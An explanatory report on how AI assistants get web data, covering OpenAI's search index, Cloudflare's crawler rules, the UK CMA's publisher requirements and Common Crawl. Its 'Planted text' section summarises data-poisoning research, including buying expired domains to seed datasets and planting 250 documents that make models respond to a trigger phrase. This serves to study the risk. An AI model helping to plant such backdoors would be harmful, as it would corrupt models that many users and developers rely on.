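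Accounts of OpenAI's timetable conflict. Rudzki writes that OpenAI began the index in 2023 and aimed to reach 80 percent by the end of that year. The court describes the goal but gives no date. Turley testified in April 2025 that OpenAI hadn't "even gotten to the 80 percent yet", according to a US Department of Justice exhibit that reproduces his testimony. Business Standard reported that the goal was still years away. Turley also estimated that just over half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries, and he expected the final 20 percent to be full of them.

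Rudzki and the court also differ on what the five years mean. Rudzki writes that OpenAI would need at least that long, even with Google's data, to learn whether it could answer every query itself. In the court's written opinion, five years is closer to a deadline. Turley said OpenAI should reconsider its strategy if it couldn't build an index that could "stand on its own feet" within that time. The court's version is safer to rely on because the court used this testimony to decide how long rivals should be able to license Google's results.

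OpenAI had made clear progress by the summer of 2026, when its own index supplied most of the search results that RESONEO saw on free accounts. RESONEO counted results rather than queries, so its figures don't show how close OpenAI is to its goal.

### Can language models make up for missing search data?

Tech Policy Press published an argument that competitors can replicate Google's index, since OpenAI and Neeva built their services without access to it. Neeva is a fair example, but ChatGPT is a weaker one because it still relies partly on scraped Google results.

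A better argument is that language models can work with a weaker search engine than people can. *The Moat of the Search Index*, in the newsletter robonomics, points out that a person usually types one query and looks at the first result or two, so the order of the results matters a great deal. A model can reword the query, open many pages and combine what it finds, which makes up for the failure of any single search.

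Simple probability supports this, up to a point. If each search has a chance p of finding a useful page, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of k searches succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single search has a 50 percent chance of finding a page, at least one of four differently worded searches will find it 94 percent of the time. But if the page isn't in the index, no wording will find it. Rewording also requires some knowledge of which queries work. Microsoft's Michael Schechter testified that Copilot might not know how to write the best query for nearby pizza restaurants because Bing receives too few local queries, according to the US Department of Justice's exhibit.

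Models can also replace some of the click data that engineers use to train ranking systems. Google's RankEmbed, which matches queries and pages by meaning, was trained on one hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models. It gave better results than they did and was particularly helpful for rare queries. It still learned from Google's search logs, along with scores from human raters.

In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared ranking models trained on users' clicks with models trained on relevance judgments by a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers, some of whom work for the Chinese search company Baidu, used a public dataset and one from Baidu. The language model judged about 2.6 million pairs of queries and pages in 6 to 52 hours, depending on the method. At the hourly chip price the researchers quote,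 that comes to roughly $40 to $330, so relevance labels are no longer a serious expense.

Models trained on clicks ranked pages better for common queries, while those trained on a language model's judgments did better for queries of medium and low frequency. This challenges the idea that rivals need click records most for rare queries. Rare queries get few clicks, and people tend to click whatever is near the top, whereas a language model can judge a page that nobody has clicked. Clicks seemed to better capture a page's authority and quality, which are harder to judge from its text. Training on both kinds of data improved results at every frequency level.

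The experiment tested only ranking. For each query, Yu and colleagues had the language model judge up to ten results that an existing search engine had already found and ranked. A new company would first have to find those pages itself. The study also compared queries by frequency, not by how recent their subjects were. OpenAI's choices are more informative about recent subjects. RESONEO's tests showed that even free accounts relied far more on Google for facts that change within the day than for stable ones.

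Some companies that built indexes without Google's data have still used data from users. Brave has browsing data that some users of its browser contribute. Exa may depend less on such data, but Brave says that Exa's index is much smaller. OpenAI can learn from ChatGPT's users, and Turley testified that queries, clicks and users' locations help in building an index. ChatGPT's popularity could therefore start its own feedback loop, which a smaller newcomer would find hard to match.

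Officials disagree about how much Google's search data helps its AI products. In September 2025 the US District Court found no proof that the data made Google's AI answers better than its competitors', and noted that Gemini had no distinct lead in factual accuracy. According to PPC Land, the European Commission concluded in July 2026 that the data makes Google's chatbots better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant at searching and retrieving web content. Both findings could be right, because Gemini may find pages more reliably, but a rival's model can make up part of the difference by searching again and reading more.

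## Who decides which crawlers may read a website?

Money and search data are of little use to a company whose crawler can't get into websites. Each owner decides which crawlers to admit, but Google and Cloudflare set many of the terms. Google decides how it will use the pages its crawler copies, and Cloudflare chooses the default settings for a large part of the web. Since June 2026, rules from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) have also applied to Google's use of publishers' pages in its AI products.

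### Why websites admit Googlebot

Crawling uses a website's bandwidth, and the owner traditionally gets visitors in return. In June 2025, Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI crawled 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000, according to *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic because much of their crawling is for training, which isn't meant to send visitors to websites, though owners still pay for the bandwidth it uses.

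A site that blocks Googlebot also gives up its place in the dominant search engine. Google handles about 90 percent of searches in the UK, and the CMA concluded that publishers there have no realistic choice but to let it crawl. *Google's AI advantage*, a January 2026 post by Palmieri and Hufnagel on Cloudflare's blog, examined sites that use Cloudflare's AI-blocking tool. From July 2025 to January 2026, nearly seven times as many of these sites blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. Their owners chose to use a blocking tool, so they may be more hostile to AI crawlers than most site owners.

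The rules in robots.txt files show a similar pattern, with an important difference between training and search. TechnologyChecker published these counts, which it credits to Cloudflare's public statistics service, Radar:

| Crawler | Main use | Files that tell it to stay out of some or all pages | Files that explicitly let it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 520 | 326 |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 446 | 283 |
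| PerplexityBot | Search | 344 | 323 |
| Googlebot | Search and AI | 322 | 289 |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search | 268 | 295 |
| Bingbot | Search and AI | 215 | 217 |

Most of the 322 refusals of Googlebot cover only part of a site, such as its login pages. Palmieri and Hufnagel found almost no sites that blocked Googlebot entirely. More sites explicitly allow OpenAI's search crawler than restrict it, so owners seem to object much more to training than to appearing in ChatGPT's search results.

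### How much more of the web Googlebot reaches

Cloudflare can compare crawlers because their requests pass through its network on the way to its customers' sites. Over two months, it sampled page addresses and counted how many each crawler had successfully opened. Googlebot had opened about 8 percent of them. Palmieri and Hufnagel give the other crawlers' results as ratios to Googlebot's. The shares in the last column are calculated from those ratios.

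| Crawler | Pages Googlebot reached for each page this crawler reached | Approximate share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 1 | 8% |
| ClaudeBot | 1.70 | 4.7% |
| GPTBot | 1.76 | 4.5% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.99 | 2.7% |
| Bingbot | 3.26 | 2.5% |
| Amazonbot | 5.09 | 1.6% |
| Applebot | 14.87 | 0.5% |
| PerplexityBot | 166.98 | 0.05% |

In an earlier Cloudflare sample, Googlebot crawled 11.6 percent of pages, 3.2 times GPTBot's 3.6 percent. In the later sample, Googlebot's share was about a third lower and GPTBot's about a quarter higher. Cloudflare doesn't explain the change. More obscure pages in the later sample would probably have lowered both shares, so GPTBot may well have been crawling more widely by then.

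A crawler can miss a page because the site refused it or because its operator never tried to visit, and the ratios that Palmieri and Hufnagel present as evidence of Google's unfair advantage include both cases. Few sites block Bingbot, yet it reached fewer pages than GPTBot, which many sites block. Most of Bingbot's gap with Google must therefore come from Microsoft's own decisions about what to crawl. The same is probably true of PerplexityBot, since Perplexity has bought search results from others.

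A rough calculation suggests that refusals explain only part of the gap for training crawlers too. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. If those sites had an average number of pages and a training crawler reached everything else that Googlebot did, Googlebot would reach about 1.2 times as many pages as the training crawler (1 ÷ 0.83). For that ratio to be 1.7, the sites that refuse training would have to hold about 41 percent of the pages Googlebot reached. That's possible if they are mostly large publishers. A newspaper's archive may also be worth more to an AI company than the same number of ordinary pages.

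### When one crawler serves several purposes

Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI products, so a website owner who admits it for search traffic also supplies the AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade the same owner to admit a crawler that sends far fewer visitors, or pay for the content. Palmieri and Hufnagel argue that Google has little reason to pay for pages it already gets for free, and that this also discourages its competitors from paying.

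Mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot accounted for 44.7 percent of all AI crawling in the first quarter of 2026, about the same share as crawlers used only for training, according to *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, an unsigned page outside Cloudflare's own site. The page ranks Googlebot first, with 23.7 percent of crawler traffic, ahead of GPTBot with 17.0 percent and ClaudeBot with 14.4 percent.

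Google offers a partial opt-out. An owner can block "Google-Extended" in robots.txt to keep pages out of Gemini and some of Google's developer services without affecting their place in search. But this setting doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google treats as part of Search.

Google-Extended is only a label that Google looks for in a site's robots.txt file. Layershift's *Which AI Bots Should You Allow on Your Website?* points out that it never requests a page, so an owner won't find it in the server's logs, whether or not Google is respecting the opt-out. Apple's equivalent, Applebot-Extended, works the same way. Microsoft has instead used tags in each page's code. A NOARCHIVE tag keeps the page out of Copilot's answers and Microsoft's training data, while NOCACHE lets Copilot use only the page's address, title and a short extract. Pages with either tag stay in Bing's search results.

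### Cloudflare's change of plan

Lee and Becker report in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that more than 20 percent of web domains route their traffic through Cloudflare. Cloudflare can stop a crawler before its request reaches the website, which robots.txt can't do. This gives Cloudflare a lot of influence over what crawlers can read, and an outage at Cloudflare can cut off many sites at once.

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking known AI crawlers by default and asking the owners of new sites whether to let them in. AlternativeTo's *Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default and launches Pay Per Crawl* describes a private trial in which selected publishers could charge AI companies for access. In Cloudflare's press release, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, welcomed the change as a step toward fair payment. A year later, Cloudflare announced a broader tool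 that customers could use to charge people or bots for web pages, datasets and connections between programs, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*. These tools only work on crawlers that a site can do without, which for most sites excludes Googlebot.

On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare announced a plan that would have put direct pressure on Google. It sorted AI crawlers by purpose into Search, Training and Agent (crawlers that visit a page at a user's request).

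From September 15, Cloudflare would by default block Training and Agent crawlers on new domains' pages with advertisements but still admit Search crawlers. If a crawler had several uses, Cloudflare would apply the strictest of the rules for those uses. Any site that had chosen to block training would therefore also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, unless its owner opted out of the change. Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare also intended to move existing free customers to the new defaults if they hadn't changed their settings by September 15.

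If 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block training and Cloudflare handles 20 percent of domains, up to 3.4 percent of all domains could have disappeared from Google's results. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* quotes Cloudflare as hoping the plan would encourage companies to split their crawlers. But the threat was awkward for Cloudflare, because its own customers would have been the first to lose visitors.

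Cloudflare retreated in two steps. On August 21, Lee, in *Say it once*, announced that a mixed-use crawler could keep its access to sites that refuse training if its operator met four conditions:

- It respects a refusal of training in robots.txt.
- It lets sites opt out of AI summaries.
- It shows owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on how those pages did in search.
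- It can demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

Lee also dropped most of the planned default blocks. New customers who say they earn money from advertising now refuse training by default, while other new customers start with no blocks. The post doesn't mention moving existing free customers to new defaults.

On September 15, Cloudflare introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training. It adds a rule against AI training to a site's robots.txt and blocks crawlers used only for training, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot can still crawl the site for search because Cloudflare has labelled them "Accountable". Owners can still choose a stricter Block setting, which now shuts out all three, even for search. According to Rijo, Cloudflare moved sites that already blocked training to the milder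 treatment, turning their blocks into a robots.txt rule. Fewer than 1 percent of Cloudflare's sites refuse search crawlers.

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the result as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour sites' refusals of AI training, but Microsoft does not yet support them in robots.txt. Rijo gives early 2027 as Microsoft's target for adding that support. Microsoft's promise is therefore the clearest concession Cloudflare won, and Google kept its single crawler.

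Until Microsoft starts supporting the new setting, Bingbot can enter a site that refuses training in robots.txt without Microsoft acting on that refusal. Owners who want to be sure can also add Microsoft's NOARCHIVE tag.

The outcome is rather hard on OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already done what Cloudflare asked by running separate crawlers for training. Cloudflare blocks those crawlers outright. Googlebot still copies the page, and the owner has to trust Google not to train on it. If Google keeps its word, the page stays out of training in both cases, but the owner can check this only for the blocked crawlers.

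The new setting matters less for assistants' web searches, because it doesn't affect search crawlers. The Agent setting could matter more. If a manufacturer blocks agents, ChatGPT may be unable to open the full recall notice for the baby monitor, even though the notice is in its index. Gemini's page-reading tool checks Google's stored copies first, so it might still be able to read the notice.

### How a crawler proves its identity

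Rules for particular crawlers are only useful if a website can tell the real Googlebot from an impostor. Websites commonly check by comparing the visitor's network address with a list that the crawler's operator publishes. Under a newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, the operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. The signature proves who sent the request, but the website can't tell from it how the sender will use the page.

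To earn Cloudflare's "Verified" label, an operator must show that its bot identifies itself accurately and doesn't abuse its access. Cloudflare used to admit Verified bots by default, but since July 2026 it has admitted them only to sites that allow their type of use. It still blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker write that the threat of losing Verified status across more than 20 percent of domains is a strong deterrent.

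Cloudflare is also testing a way for sites to state how much a bot may keep. The strictest level lets a bot use a page but store nothing, the middle one lets it index the page, quote extracts and link back, and the loosest lets it summarise and reproduce the page. Bots that reproduce whole pages can't be Verified. That rule could become a problem for search services that supply long passages to AI models, depending on how Cloudflare interprets it.

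These signals work only if the crawler's operator agrees to read them. Google's John Mueller has said that Cloudflare's robots.txt directive has no effect, according to SEO Day's *Mueller*. The refusals in Cloudflare's newer setting are more likely to work because they can use names that operators already recognise, such as Google-Extended.

In October 2026, Cloudflare announced ongoing checks on whether Verified bots respect robots.txt and slow down when a server signals too many requests (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026). Such checks have become more important as automated visits have grown. More than half of the traffic to Cloudflare's sites is now automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

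Verification could help a small search company. Owners who have never heard of its crawler might admit it because Cloudflare has checked it, and Lee and Becker say they are making the process more open. But the company then needs one private firm's approval to reach a fifth of the web's domains. If it wants to use the same crawler for search and training, it also has to give website owners page-by-page reports. Google has long offered owners detailed search reports, whereas a start-up would have to build the whole reporting system.

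Bots that work for someone other than the company that built them pose a further difficulty. Lee and Becker propose that each request carry the name of the operator behind it, even when it passes through several intermediaries. They acknowledge that this may not suit people who need privacy, or small sources of traffic that can't risk being identifiable.

### What the UK requires of Google

The CMA can impose rules on companies with "strategic market status", the UK legal term for entrenched power in a digital market. It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, published on June 3, 2026, sets rules for how Google's generative AI uses pages crawled for search. "Publisher" here means anyone who makes content available on the web, including shops and blogs as well as newspapers.

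Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding, in Search and in other products such as Gemini. It must not lower a site's position in ordinary results for using these controls. It also must not get around a refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, though it may still use open datasets that contain the pages. A refusal doesn't oblige Google to remove pages from models it has already trained.

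The CMA also requires Google to explain how it uses publishers' content and to attribute it clearly in AI answers. Publishers will see how often their pages appear in Google's AI search features and how often people click on them, separately from ordinary search. They won't see separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Most of these duties were due to begin after six months, on December 3, 2026. Google has nine months, until March 3, 2027, to offer page-by-page control over grounding in Search. That control would let a consumer magazine make a recall notice available to AI Overviews but withhold the product tests that its subscribers pay for. If the magazine could only control the whole site, it would have to offer both or neither.

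Google argued that page-level controls would require constant recrawling, which would burden both Google and publishers, and would make results less consistent for users. The CMA had seen no evidence that the controls would require more crawling, and it noted that Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes. Google later told the CMA that the controls were feasible but that it would need the nine months to build them.

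Google also resisted letting publishers refuse training and grounding separately outside Search. It said some publishers would accept grounding for the traffic but refuse the training that makes AI products possible, which it called free-riding. The CMA didn't require separate choices outside Search, because its main concern was whether Google could use its power in search to help its other AI products. It also didn't require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because it thought they might make the choices too complicated.

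The rules apply to answers shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. A British newspaper could keep an article out of AI Overviews in London but still have it appear in one in New York, unless Google chooses to apply the controls outside the UK. The CMA added a ban on retaliation so that Google can't punish a site in other countries for using the UK controls.

### Should Google have to split its crawler?

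Cloudflare and many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could admit the search crawler and block the AI crawler with its own firewall. Palmieri and Hufnagel object that the CMA's approach leaves Google in charge of the opt-out and gives publishers little way to tell if Google ignores it. They note that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers and say that its existing opt-outs have failed to give Cloudflare's customers real control.

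The BBC, the Guardian's owner and several publishers' associations made similar arguments to the CMA. Some said separate crawlers would let them see how much Google was crawling for each purpose. Others thought separate crawlers would make it easier to sell content through outside marketplaces, because a publisher could block the AI crawler until Google paid.

Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt search and bring consumers no tangible benefit. Microsoft also told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate, but Microsoft has a stake because its crawler, Bingbot, serves both search and AI.

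The CMA judged controls and separation about equally effective, so it chose between them on cost. Small costs per website would add up across Google's index. If a second crawler cost each site 10 pence a year (an invented figure), a billion sites would pay £100 million in total. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the Guardian's owner said the extra load on their servers wouldn't be significant, but the total cost across all sites could still be large. The CMA also rejected the comparison with Google's other crawlers because they work on a much smaller scale than Googlebot.

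Separating the crawlers might not keep pages out of Google's AI. A site that blocked the AI crawler would still give all its pages to the search crawler, and Google could copy them from one system to the other. The CMA would therefore have to inspect Google's internal systems under either approach. This is a strong argument against the claim that only separation can work, but a weaker answer to publishers who want their own records of what Google takes and a point at which to demand payment.

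The CMA's approach therefore depends heavily on its supervision of Google. Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year, and then annually if the CMA is satisfied. Cloudflare and several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided that Google's implementation plan and reports would be enough, though it can commission outside experts later.

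Even a reliable opt-out may be hard for a newspaper to use, because AI Overviews appear prominently on Google's results page and Google may base the answer on a competitor's article instead. Some publishers told the CMA that they might feel unable to refuse for this reason, and asked it to speed up work on fair payment. The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and says it will bring forward further measures if needed.

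The requirement could narrow Google's advantage over other AI companies, but only by reducing what Google can use. It doesn't oblige any site to admit OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers, and it doesn't bind the companies that scrape Google's results. If a newspaper withholds an article from AI Overviews but keeps it in ordinary search, a scraper could still copy the headline and excerpt from Google and supply them to ChatGPT.

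## How much does AI training depend on one public crawl?

The UK's rules allow Google to keep using open datasets that contain a publisher's pages, even if the publisher has opted out of Google's AI products. The best-known source of such datasets is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Developers have trained many language models on it, so a gap or an error in this one archive can affect models from companies that otherwise have little in common.

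### What Common Crawl collects

Gil Elbaz, who had co-founded an advertising technology company that Google bought, set up Common Crawl as a US nonprofit in 2007. He wanted to give researchers web data they couldn't afford to collect themselves. Common Crawl says that it has about 18 staff, that Elbaz still chairs the board, and that Amazon hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme that lets anyone download it for free.

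Elbaz's family foundation provided nearly all of Common Crawl's money for 15 years. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) describes donations from AI companies and others as a small fraction of its needs and denies that donors control what it collects. But "small" is hard to accept for 2023, because the two gifts made up 39 percent of that year's revenue, which Cause IQ, a publisher of nonprofit data, lists as about $1.3 million.

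Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) describes a crawl of 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, which its crawler, CCBot, visited over two weeks. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. The crawl covers a small part of the web, equal to about 2 percent of the 100 billion pages that Google processes for possible indexing. In a report for the Mozilla Foundation, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), Common Crawl's main crawl engineer rejects the common claim that the archive contains the entire web.

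CCBot therefore has to choose. It favours sites that are close to the rest of the web by links, using a measure called harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from site y to site x, and the sum covers every site y other than x. A site that 100 others link to directly gets 100 points from them. If those 100 sites were each two links away, it would get only 50 points from them. A local newspaper that few outsiders link to will score poorly however good its reporting is.

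### One page's route into a training set

Suppose a consumer magazine publishes a review of the Lumo 3 baby monitor. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, downloads the page if the magazine's site scores well enough and its robots.txt file allows the crawler. CCBot cuts off anything beyond 5 mebibytes (about 5 million characters of plain English text). Common Crawl stores the server's response in one file, details such as the page's links in a second, and the plain text in a third.

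Developers rarely train on the raw crawl. They or other organisations first filter out menus, duplicates, unwanted languages and text that looks like spam. Google made an early filtered dataset, C4, from a single monthly crawl in 2019. The AI company Hugging Face made FineWeb, a more recent English dataset.

A review might get into FineWeb but not into FineWeb-Edu, a subset meant to be more educational. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes how Hugging Face built the subset. A language model scored half a million extracts, and Hugging Face used those scores to train a program that needed much less computing power and could score hundreds of millions more. Text must score at least 3 out of 5 to be included. An explanation of how radio signals travel would probably pass, while a list of recalled serial numbers probably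 wouldn't.

A developer then mixes the surviving text with books, code and other sources, and trains a model on the mixture. If the magazine later corrects the review, another crawl may collect the new version, but the old one remains in the archive.

### How much models have relied on it

The clearest historical case is GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose successor became the basis for ChatGPT. Common Crawl says it supplied more than 80 percent of GPT-3's training text, while the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, puts the figure at 60 percent. Both are right, because OpenAI did not sample its sources in proportion to their size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists about 410 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of filtered Common Crawl text out of roughly 500 billion available. But OpenAI sampled smaller sources that it considered better, such as Wikipedia,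 at a higher rate, so only 60 percent of the text used in training came from Common Crawl.

Baack's report found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, or about 30, had used filtered versions of Common Crawl. This figure doesn't reflect how much of each model's data came from Common Crawl, so a model that took a tenth of its data from there counts as much as GPT-3, which took a larger share.

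The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training mixes, so no one can repeat the count for today's leading assistants. Some open developers do publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI's documentation for *Olmo 3* (2025) shows that about three quarters of the text in its main training stage came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl also hosts a training dataset that Nvidia built from the archive.

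The largest AI companies depend on Common Crawl less than they once did, since they can crawl the web themselves. In one measurement by Cloudflare, GPTBot visited 29 percent of the websites the company protects, Meta's crawler 22 percent and ClaudeBot 19 percent. But companies with their own crawlers may still want Common Crawl's older copies, because a new crawl can't recover pages that have disappeared.

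### Publishers' attempts to leave

The share of sites that refuse CCBot varies with the sites counted. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5 percent of the million most visited websites refused it in 2025. Zyte, which sells web scraping, found in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that 7.3 percent of 11,100 sites refused CCBot by name and another 27.2 percent refused all bots. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3 percent of the 504 news publishers it checked refused CCBot, the highest share for any crawler in the report.

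These counts cover only robots.txt. In *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, Mohanadasan (2026) warns that a content delivery network such as Cloudflare may also block CCBot without telling the site's owner.

Publishers have also asked Common Crawl to delete what it already holds. In November 2025, the Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner into what happened to those requests. PPC Land's account gives the main findings:

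- The archive held millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge readers. Many news sites send the full article and then run a script in the reader's browser to hide it from non-subscribers. CCBot never runs the script, so it keeps the whole text.
- Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that it had removed about 50 percent of their members' content. Other publishers heard 70 or 80 percent. But Reisner found no content file in the archive with a modification date later than 2016.
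- The search tool on Common Crawl's website reported "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains in crawls that did contain their pages. At least one publisher had relied on the tool to conclude that its articles were gone.

Common Crawl replied the same day that it had not lied to publishers. It said that CCBot doesn't log in to sites or go behind paywalls, and that it can't edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public tools. It added that the search tool was never meant to confirm removals.

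Both sides say that the old files remain unedited, and CCBot can collect a subscriber-only article without logging in if the site sends the text to every visitor. But Common Crawl's reply doesn't explain the removal percentages, and a publisher that heard "50 percent" could reasonably have thought that half its articles were gone.

The dispute has grown since. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out by April. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it had. Digital Content Next argued in its letter that copyright owners shouldn't have to opt out. Common Crawl now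 publishes a register of legal opt-out requests, in which one entry covers more than 900 news websites.

Common Crawl also has an interest in persuading sites to stay, and it offers website owners a free guide to remaining visible in "the crawl that trains" AI systems.

### What many models can get wrong together

A shared source makes it more likely that many models miss the same thing. Suppose five developers crawl the web separately, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing a particular page. If the misses are independent, all five will miss it about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3⁵), compared with 30 percent if they all use one archive that has the same chance of missing it. For real crawlers, the probability falls between these two figures, because they all find pages by following links and tend to overlook the same poorly connected sites.

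The best-documented gap in Common Crawl is its coverage of languages other than English. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and since December 2024 it has asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites. Filtering can widen the gap. C4 and FineWeb keep only English, and even a multilingual dataset can lose a page if software misidentifies the page's language. Common Crawl and its partners have released a test of such software that covers 109 languages, but a better test won't help much with languages that have little text to begin with.

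Refusals may also be changing which news gets into training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified 3,668 news outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses them. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55 percent refused GPTBot, compared with only 4 percent of those rated low. The share of FineWeb's text that came from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 percent in its 2020 data to 0.26 percent in its 2025 data. That is consistent with refusals driving good journalism out of training data, but it compares only two points in time, and changes in what CCBot visited could have had the same effect.

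Other evidence is more reassuring. The share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without pages whose owners had opted out. Excluding those pages barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers hurt their performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

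Common Crawl highlights a finding from *Gaperon* (Godey et al., 2026) that software for selecting high-quality text can increase benchmark contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. Developers who use the same kind of filter may all get test scores that overstate what their models can do.

### Planted text

Someone could also publish misleading web pages in the hope that developers will train on them, which researchers call data poisoning. Such pages can reach an AI assistant's answers through live search even if no model trains on them. Two studies have changed how researchers think about the risk of data poisoning.

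Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could get material into widely used datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was made. Some of the listed domains had expired and were for sale. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought enough of them for $60 to control at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. Earlier experiments had found that a similar proportion could be enough to manipulate a model. The study also estimated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia articles in a snapshot used for training.

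The researchers planted nothing harmful and warned the datasets' maintainers, so their results show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out on a model in use. The expired-domain problem is less serious for text from Common Crawl, since the archive contains the page itself and every developer downloads the same copy. But if a page is already misleading when CCBot visits, that copy stays in the archive permanently, and every developer has to filter it out.

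Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much planted text an attacker would need. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. One hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size.

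Just 250 malicious documents affected the largest model as much as the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text. They made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have meant more than 5,000 documents for the largest model. A bigger training set may therefore offer much less protection than it seems to.

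The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt today's assistants. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and it is easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than, say, to write code with a hidden flaw. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get pages past CCBot's selection and then past each developer's filters. Pages that get into Common Crawl's archive become available to every developer who uses it, though C4, FineWeb and other datasets will keep different parts of it.

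### Who would lose most without it

A public archive also makes problems easier to find. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could trace text in FineWeb-Edu to its original web address because Common Crawl and Hugging Face publish those addresses. They found that more than 20 percent of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from those pages. Outsiders can't run that check on OpenAI's or Google's private crawls.

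If Common Crawl closed, or enough good sites blocked it, Google would still have the pages Googlebot has copied, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would still have their own crawlers. Universities and small companies would have to build a crawler and persuade millions of sites to allow it, or rely on Common Crawl's old copies. The European Open Web Index is another public source of web data, but it is designed mainly for search.

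Large companies can already get data another way, by paying publishers for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while refusing others. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that powerful technology firms are restricting access to data through exclusive deals like these. A newspaper that refuses CCBot but licenses its articles to OpenAI gains some control and perhaps some income, while a university that wants to train a model loses access to the articles.

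## What happens when a search supplier fails or withdraws?

Models that are already trained would keep working if Common Crawl disappeared, but an assistant's web search stops as soon as its supplier does. Some stoppages are breakdowns, which the supplier also wants to end. Others are business decisions to close a product or make it much more expensive. Google's defences or a court may also shut out companies that copy Google's results without a licence. A spare supplier helps most with a breakdown, while a long contract is better protection against a business decision. A company that a court has shut out needs a licence or a change in the law.

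### Outages at Bing and Cloudflare

Bing failed for several hours on May 23, 2024, starting at about 9 a.m. in central Europe. Its home page was blank or showed an error. Its search API also failed, which disrupted other companies' products. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, a German search engine that also relied on Bing, could not show results. Microsoft's Copilot stopped working, and ChatGPT could still generate text but could not search the web. Microsoft has not explained the cause in detail.

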